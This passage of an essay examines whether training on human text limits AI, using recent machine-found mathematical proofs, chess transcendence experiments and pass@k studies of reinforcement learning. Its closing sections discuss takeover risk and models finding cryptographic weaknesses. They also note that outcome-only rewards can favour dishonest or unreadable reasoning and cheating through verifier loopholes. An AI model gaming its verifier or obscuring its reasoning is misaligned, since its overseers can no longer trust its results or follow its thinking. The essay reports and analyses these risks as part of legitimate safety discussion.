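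De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians have so far gained little insight from the Riemann proof. Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". That may change, since mathematicians soon simplified the unit distance disproof and the 9/4 bound. The objection also is not evidence that models can find only what humans can. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, criticises the AI companies but accepts that models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

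### Choosing questions and creating concepts

People chose the main question in all eight cases, though the systems chose some smaller ones, such as the practice variants that Gemini wrote for AlphaProof. Gangloff thinks choosing what to study is the harder part of some mathematics. Before Alan Turing could prove anything about computation in 1936, he had to see that mathematics could describe a clerk following a rulebook. A system that searches for the best example of a given object does not have to make that kind of choice.

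None of the systems has yet introduced a concept or theory that mathematicians have adopted as a subject of study in its own right. The closest examples are techniques, such as the one from the unit distance disproof that people used against the sum-product conjecture. But it is too early to conclude much from this, because most of these results are only months old and a new theory can take much longer to be adopted. Galois's main work, for example, did not appear in print until 1846, 14 years after his death.

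Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that would help with both recombination and prior art. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls it the Einstein Test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version in which the training data stops at 1901 and the model has to produce Einstein's 1905 discoveries, including special relativity.

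A model trained on everything up to 1901 would have to find more of the original ideas itself than one trained up to 1911. Gangloff describes an argument by Zahavy that language models cannot make the kind of leap that led Einstein to the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Einstein published that idea in 1907, so the model with the 1911 cutoff could learn it from its training data. It would still have to turn the idea into a theory, which took Einstein years.

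In either version, it would be hard to keep later knowledge from the model. Later editions of old texts can contain modern notes, and the wording of the question could give away part of the answer. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from. A success would be easier to check. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and a correct theory of gravity would have to give that number.

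## Does human text cap what a model can do?

Systems built on language models have found proofs and constructions that no person had found, so the argument for an imitation ceiling must have a flaw. If predicting human text is enough to take a model past the people who wrote it, there is no ceiling in any subject. But if the model also needs a verifier, the ceiling could still hold in law, politics and other fields where no program can check an answer.

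### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The argument for the ceiling assumes that predicting what people write never requires anything people haven't discovered. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this assumption in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The page's author picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right receives 8633 first and has to factorise it to predict the primes. If the primes have hundreds of digits, the author still needs only one multiplication, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them. Perfect prediction would therefore require a method that nobody has published.

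Ordinary text can be hard to predict for similar reasons. Researchers learn the results of an experiment by running it, but a model predicting the results section of their paper has to work them out from the earlier pages. Predicting mistakes can also take knowledge. To guess which wrong answer a pupil will give, it helps to know the right answer and how the pupil went wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being equally error-prone herself.

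This argument shows that the training task doesn't limit models to human level, but not that any model gets past it. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models won't factorise large numbers. One reader of the post agreed that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system can reach. The argument still supports a narrower claim, which Yudkowsky endorsed in the comments, that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model has matched the people who wrote its training text.

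A model could also be capable of more accurate answers than people give and still repeat their mistakes, because it is trained to predict what people write.

### Beating every player in the training games

A predictor can perform better if it always chooses the most likely continuation instead of picking at random. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on text records of games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The models never received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels.

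| Highest player rating in the training games | Rating the model reached |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| 1,300 | About 1,500 |
| 1,500 | No clear gain over 1,500 |

The models reached these ratings at a temperature of 0.001. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the best move a probability of 40% and each of six blunders 10%. At temperature 1 it plays the best move 40% of the time, at 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.001 practically always.

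Low temperature works like a vote among the players the model learned from, because the model's probabilities are an average of what those players would do. When players make different mistakes, they split the vote against the good move. Without the lower temperature, the model can't beat the best of those players. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the case where every player contributes equally in every position, because the model's average result is then the average of theirs.

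Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. For the model limited to 1,000-rated players, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder, so avoiding a few blunders helps a lot.

The vote fails when the players make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model did not improve on its players. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in its training games varied less than those in the other two models' games. The same would happen with facts. If most writers named Sydney instead of Canberra as Australia's capital, a model at low temperature would always get it wrong.

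This experiment shows that a model can surpass the best of the people it imitates. But many people are rated above 1,500, and the vote can only pick a move that some players would make. Zhang and colleagues stress that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't. A majority vote among writers likewise couldn't have produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none of them had one.

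### Does training with a verifier add new abilities?

FunSearch passed the human record with a model whose weights never changed. A model trained to predict human text and code can therefore be enough to pass human results, if a verifier scores its attempts and a search builds on the best ones. But developers now commonly use a verifier to train the model too. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) kept text written by language models out of the pretraining data for MAI-Thinking-1, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason.

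Such training might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after training, using pass@k with k up to 1,024.

Whether training appears to improve a model can depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Its average success rate with one attempt is 3%. With 256 attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly solve A at least once and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average is about 96%. Suppose training then raises its success rate on A to 80% but lowers its rate on B to zero. The average with one attempt rises to 40%, but the average with 256 attempts falls to 50%.

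Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They trained it on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model solved almost three times as many problems as the original with one attempt, but about 43 fewer with 256 attempts. With many attempts, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American contest, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the original also solved.

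A model could correctly guess some of that contest's whole-number answers in a thousand attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The original model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems the team could judge. The team found the same pattern in coding, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain part of the pattern in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average. If one answer in eight is right, it scores well above average and becomes more likely. If all eight are wrong, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts will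 produce a correct answer in only about 8% of such groups, so the model learns least from the problems that would extend its abilities.

The limit in these experiments is what the original model could do, not what the people who wrote its training text knew. If a model finds something unknown to people once in 200 attempts, training it to succeed every time still takes it beyond human knowledge. The results of Yue and colleagues are therefore evidence about where a trained model's abilities come from, not evidence that human text caps what a model can do.

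### Longer training and a little help

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in May 2025 that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if training continues long enough. Their method, ProRL, includes measures to keep the model trying varied answers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL in *The Invisible Leash?*, with thousands of attempts at many of the questions. Four of the ProRL researchers, including Liu, took part in the study.

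On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the original model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle. On a task about counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt and the original scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the original 40%. The ProRL model kept its lead on three other kinds of puzzle, even at the largest number of attempts. Across 3,404 questions, a later ProRL model solved 48 that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved.

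Long training therefore produced some new successes but eliminated more old ones. Other kinds of training avoid this loss. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Training on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of problems it could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced that number on four.

Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved only after many attempts or not at all, gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 percentage points. However, the new ideas may have come from the teacher, and the most advanced model has no stronger teacher.

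AlphaProof got around this by training on variants of a hard problem, some of them easy enough to solve. Its main training also raised its success rate to a level that earlier versions could not match with far more search. This is some of the best evidence that training with a verifier can extend what a model can do in practice.

The qualification "in practice" matters because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a sense it can already write any proof. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually produce the right answer. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a model succeeds often enough for anyone to see it.

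Greater reliability at each step can bring long proofs within a model's reach. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each of them right half the time. It will write a correct proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so in practice the verifier will never receive one. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, about one attempt in 170 succeeds. The model can now prove the theorem, even though it could already write every step before training. Tests on short contest problems would not reveal this effect.

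OpenAI's October results are more consistent with this account than with rare lucky guesses. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, and the success rate was roughly 9%. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that a mathematician thought brute force was "highly unlikely" to have produced the counterexample Anthropic's Fable found to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials. This evidence favours the view that training extends what models can do in practice, but it is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published tests of these models from before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't measure what the training added.

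### Where no program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning from a verifier works only on tasks whose results can be checked. *SARL* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck for fields where the right answer is ambiguous. In 2025 OpenAI's olympiad team told Scientific American that the tasks of a generally capable AI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not". That year, according to The Decoder, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expected fast progress on tasks with clearly verifiable results but was less certain that the ability would carry over to other fields.

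Williams (2026) raises the same possibility in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The skill used to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models that solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Aaronson wrote in November that the past week felt like the beginning of an AI singularity, and that he hoped it would "merely" be one for hard mathematics.

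The skill might not carry over to fields without a verifier. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* goes through Timothy Gowers's list of eight ways to look for a mathematical example. Four work better with broad knowledge and many attempts, while three others depend on judging whether an approach is worth continuing. Without a verifier, a model has to rely on that kind of judgement for the final answer as well.

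Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion from the Riemann proof. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same production line might be able to enrich it that far.

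Yudkowsky and Williams disagree less than they seem to. Even if the models' skill stays within mathematics and coding, it would still apply to much of AI research. Williams also thinks that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical work that makes models more capable, and that faster progress could follow. AlphaEvolve has already sped up Gemini's training slightly. But the tests in AI research are often flawed, as Sakana's inflated speed-ups showed, and there is no quick test for which question to study next.

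Few studies have measured transfer, and Yue and colleagues measured it only within mathematics. In the first 150 training steps, the model's success rate with one attempt rose from 9.9% to 26.1% on the problems it practised and from 10.2% to 25.1% on the test problems, so almost all of the gain carried over. In the next 300 steps, the rate rose by another 16.4 points on the practised problems but by only 3.2 on the test problems. If later gains carry over so poorly to similar problems, we can't assume that they carry over to tasks outside mathematics, such as planning a wedding. However, the model was small and practised on 2,000 problems, and a more varied set might teach more general skills.

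There is clearer evidence that the training method carries over to other tasks than that the skill does. According to another article in The Decoder, OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said that the reinforcement learning system behind the 2025 olympiad model had also helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a coding contest after writing code for almost ten hours. This shows that developers can use one system to train for several kinds of task, but not that practice in mathematics made the agent better at its work.

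Silver and Sutton expect systems to move beyond human data by learning from experience. In a passage quoted by Crouse (2025) in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, they write that knowledge from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science. If a system can learn from the results of its actions, those results can partly replace an automatic verifier, and many more subjects become testable. Such tests are slower than a proof checker, though. An experiment on a new drug can take years, and a bad action, unlike a rejected proof, can do harm.

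In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that today's language models get their competence mostly from imitation, while people get theirs entirely from reinforcement learning. He expects a future kind of AI to work more like the human brain in this respect. If he is right, any limit that imitation places on AI capabilities would protect people only until developers built that kind of AI.

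So far, the evidence supports Yudkowsky's claim about testable subjects better than any claim about other subjects. Human text has not capped what models can do in mathematics. Where people can't agree on what counts as a right answer, it is hard to measure whether a model has surpassed them.

### What is left of the safety reassurance

Progress in mathematics did not slow near human level. People who found the imitation ceiling reassuring had expected a slowdown that would leave time to react. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 missed an olympiad gold medal by one point in July 2024, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 28 months later. Williams reports that superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

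In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and many others once dismissed the risk of AI taking over. They said warning signs would come first, such as an AI solving a Millennium problem, and that the time to panic would be then. He objects to people who now choose a new warning sign each time a model reaches the old one.

Model abilities that go beyond existing human knowledge have also begun to affect security. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

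The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, because those standards rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to these standards over several years. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move the most critical systems earlier. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

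Because the companies have not published their methods, outsiders can't tell how much the models did or how practical the attacks would be. Intelligence agencies may also have known about the weaknesses already. But people trust a cryptographic system because experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it. If a model can find what those experts missed, that record of failure is less reassuring. Cryptography also suits search with a verifier, because it is usually easy to test whether an attack recovers a secret key.

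A model that learns by imitating people might be reassuring even without a limit on its ability, because it might have human-like motives and reason in ways people can follow. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a strong version of this hope in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine and reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. Most of these arguments involve some part of the system taking control of its behaviour for that part's own ends, which Cohen and Hutter find implausible.

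Yudkowsky is more doubtful. He would be surprised if even a model trained only to predict human text thought as people do, because predicting human text is a different task from being human. A reader objected that most of his post is about how hard the task is, which doesn't settle how a model thinks. Cohen and Hutter could also be right about how an imitator behaves even if it doesn't think like a person.

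Their conclusion does not cover a model that developers have also trained to satisfy a verifier. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that such training usually rewards only the final answer. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning is clear, muddled or dishonest, so the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. If the verifier has a loophole, the reward can even favour cheating, as the score did in AlphaEvolve's puzzle with the three guards.

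Whether we can trust a model because it learned from people depends partly on the debate about pass@k. If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing behaviour more reliable, the trained model may keep much of what it learned from people. Yue and colleagues found some support for the view that reinforcement learning works this way. On two contest problems, the original model would have been likely to write the same answers as the trained model. This reason for trusting a model weakens as the model learns more that it could not have produced before.

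Byrnes thinks today's language models are basically fine, and mostly credits imitation for this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he worries about much more capable systems that would be "systematically different" from these models, even if they came out of the same research. Good behaviour in today's models is therefore weak evidence about such systems.

The recent proofs give mixed evidence on whether people will be able to follow what models produce. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts had worked out how the quasi-Riemann proof works within two weeks of its release in October. The Unique Games paper and the full Riemann proof have been much harder to follow. People can use Lean to check a proof they don't understand, but they have no comparable way to check a business plan, a policy, or whether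 a model is pursuing the aims its developers intended.
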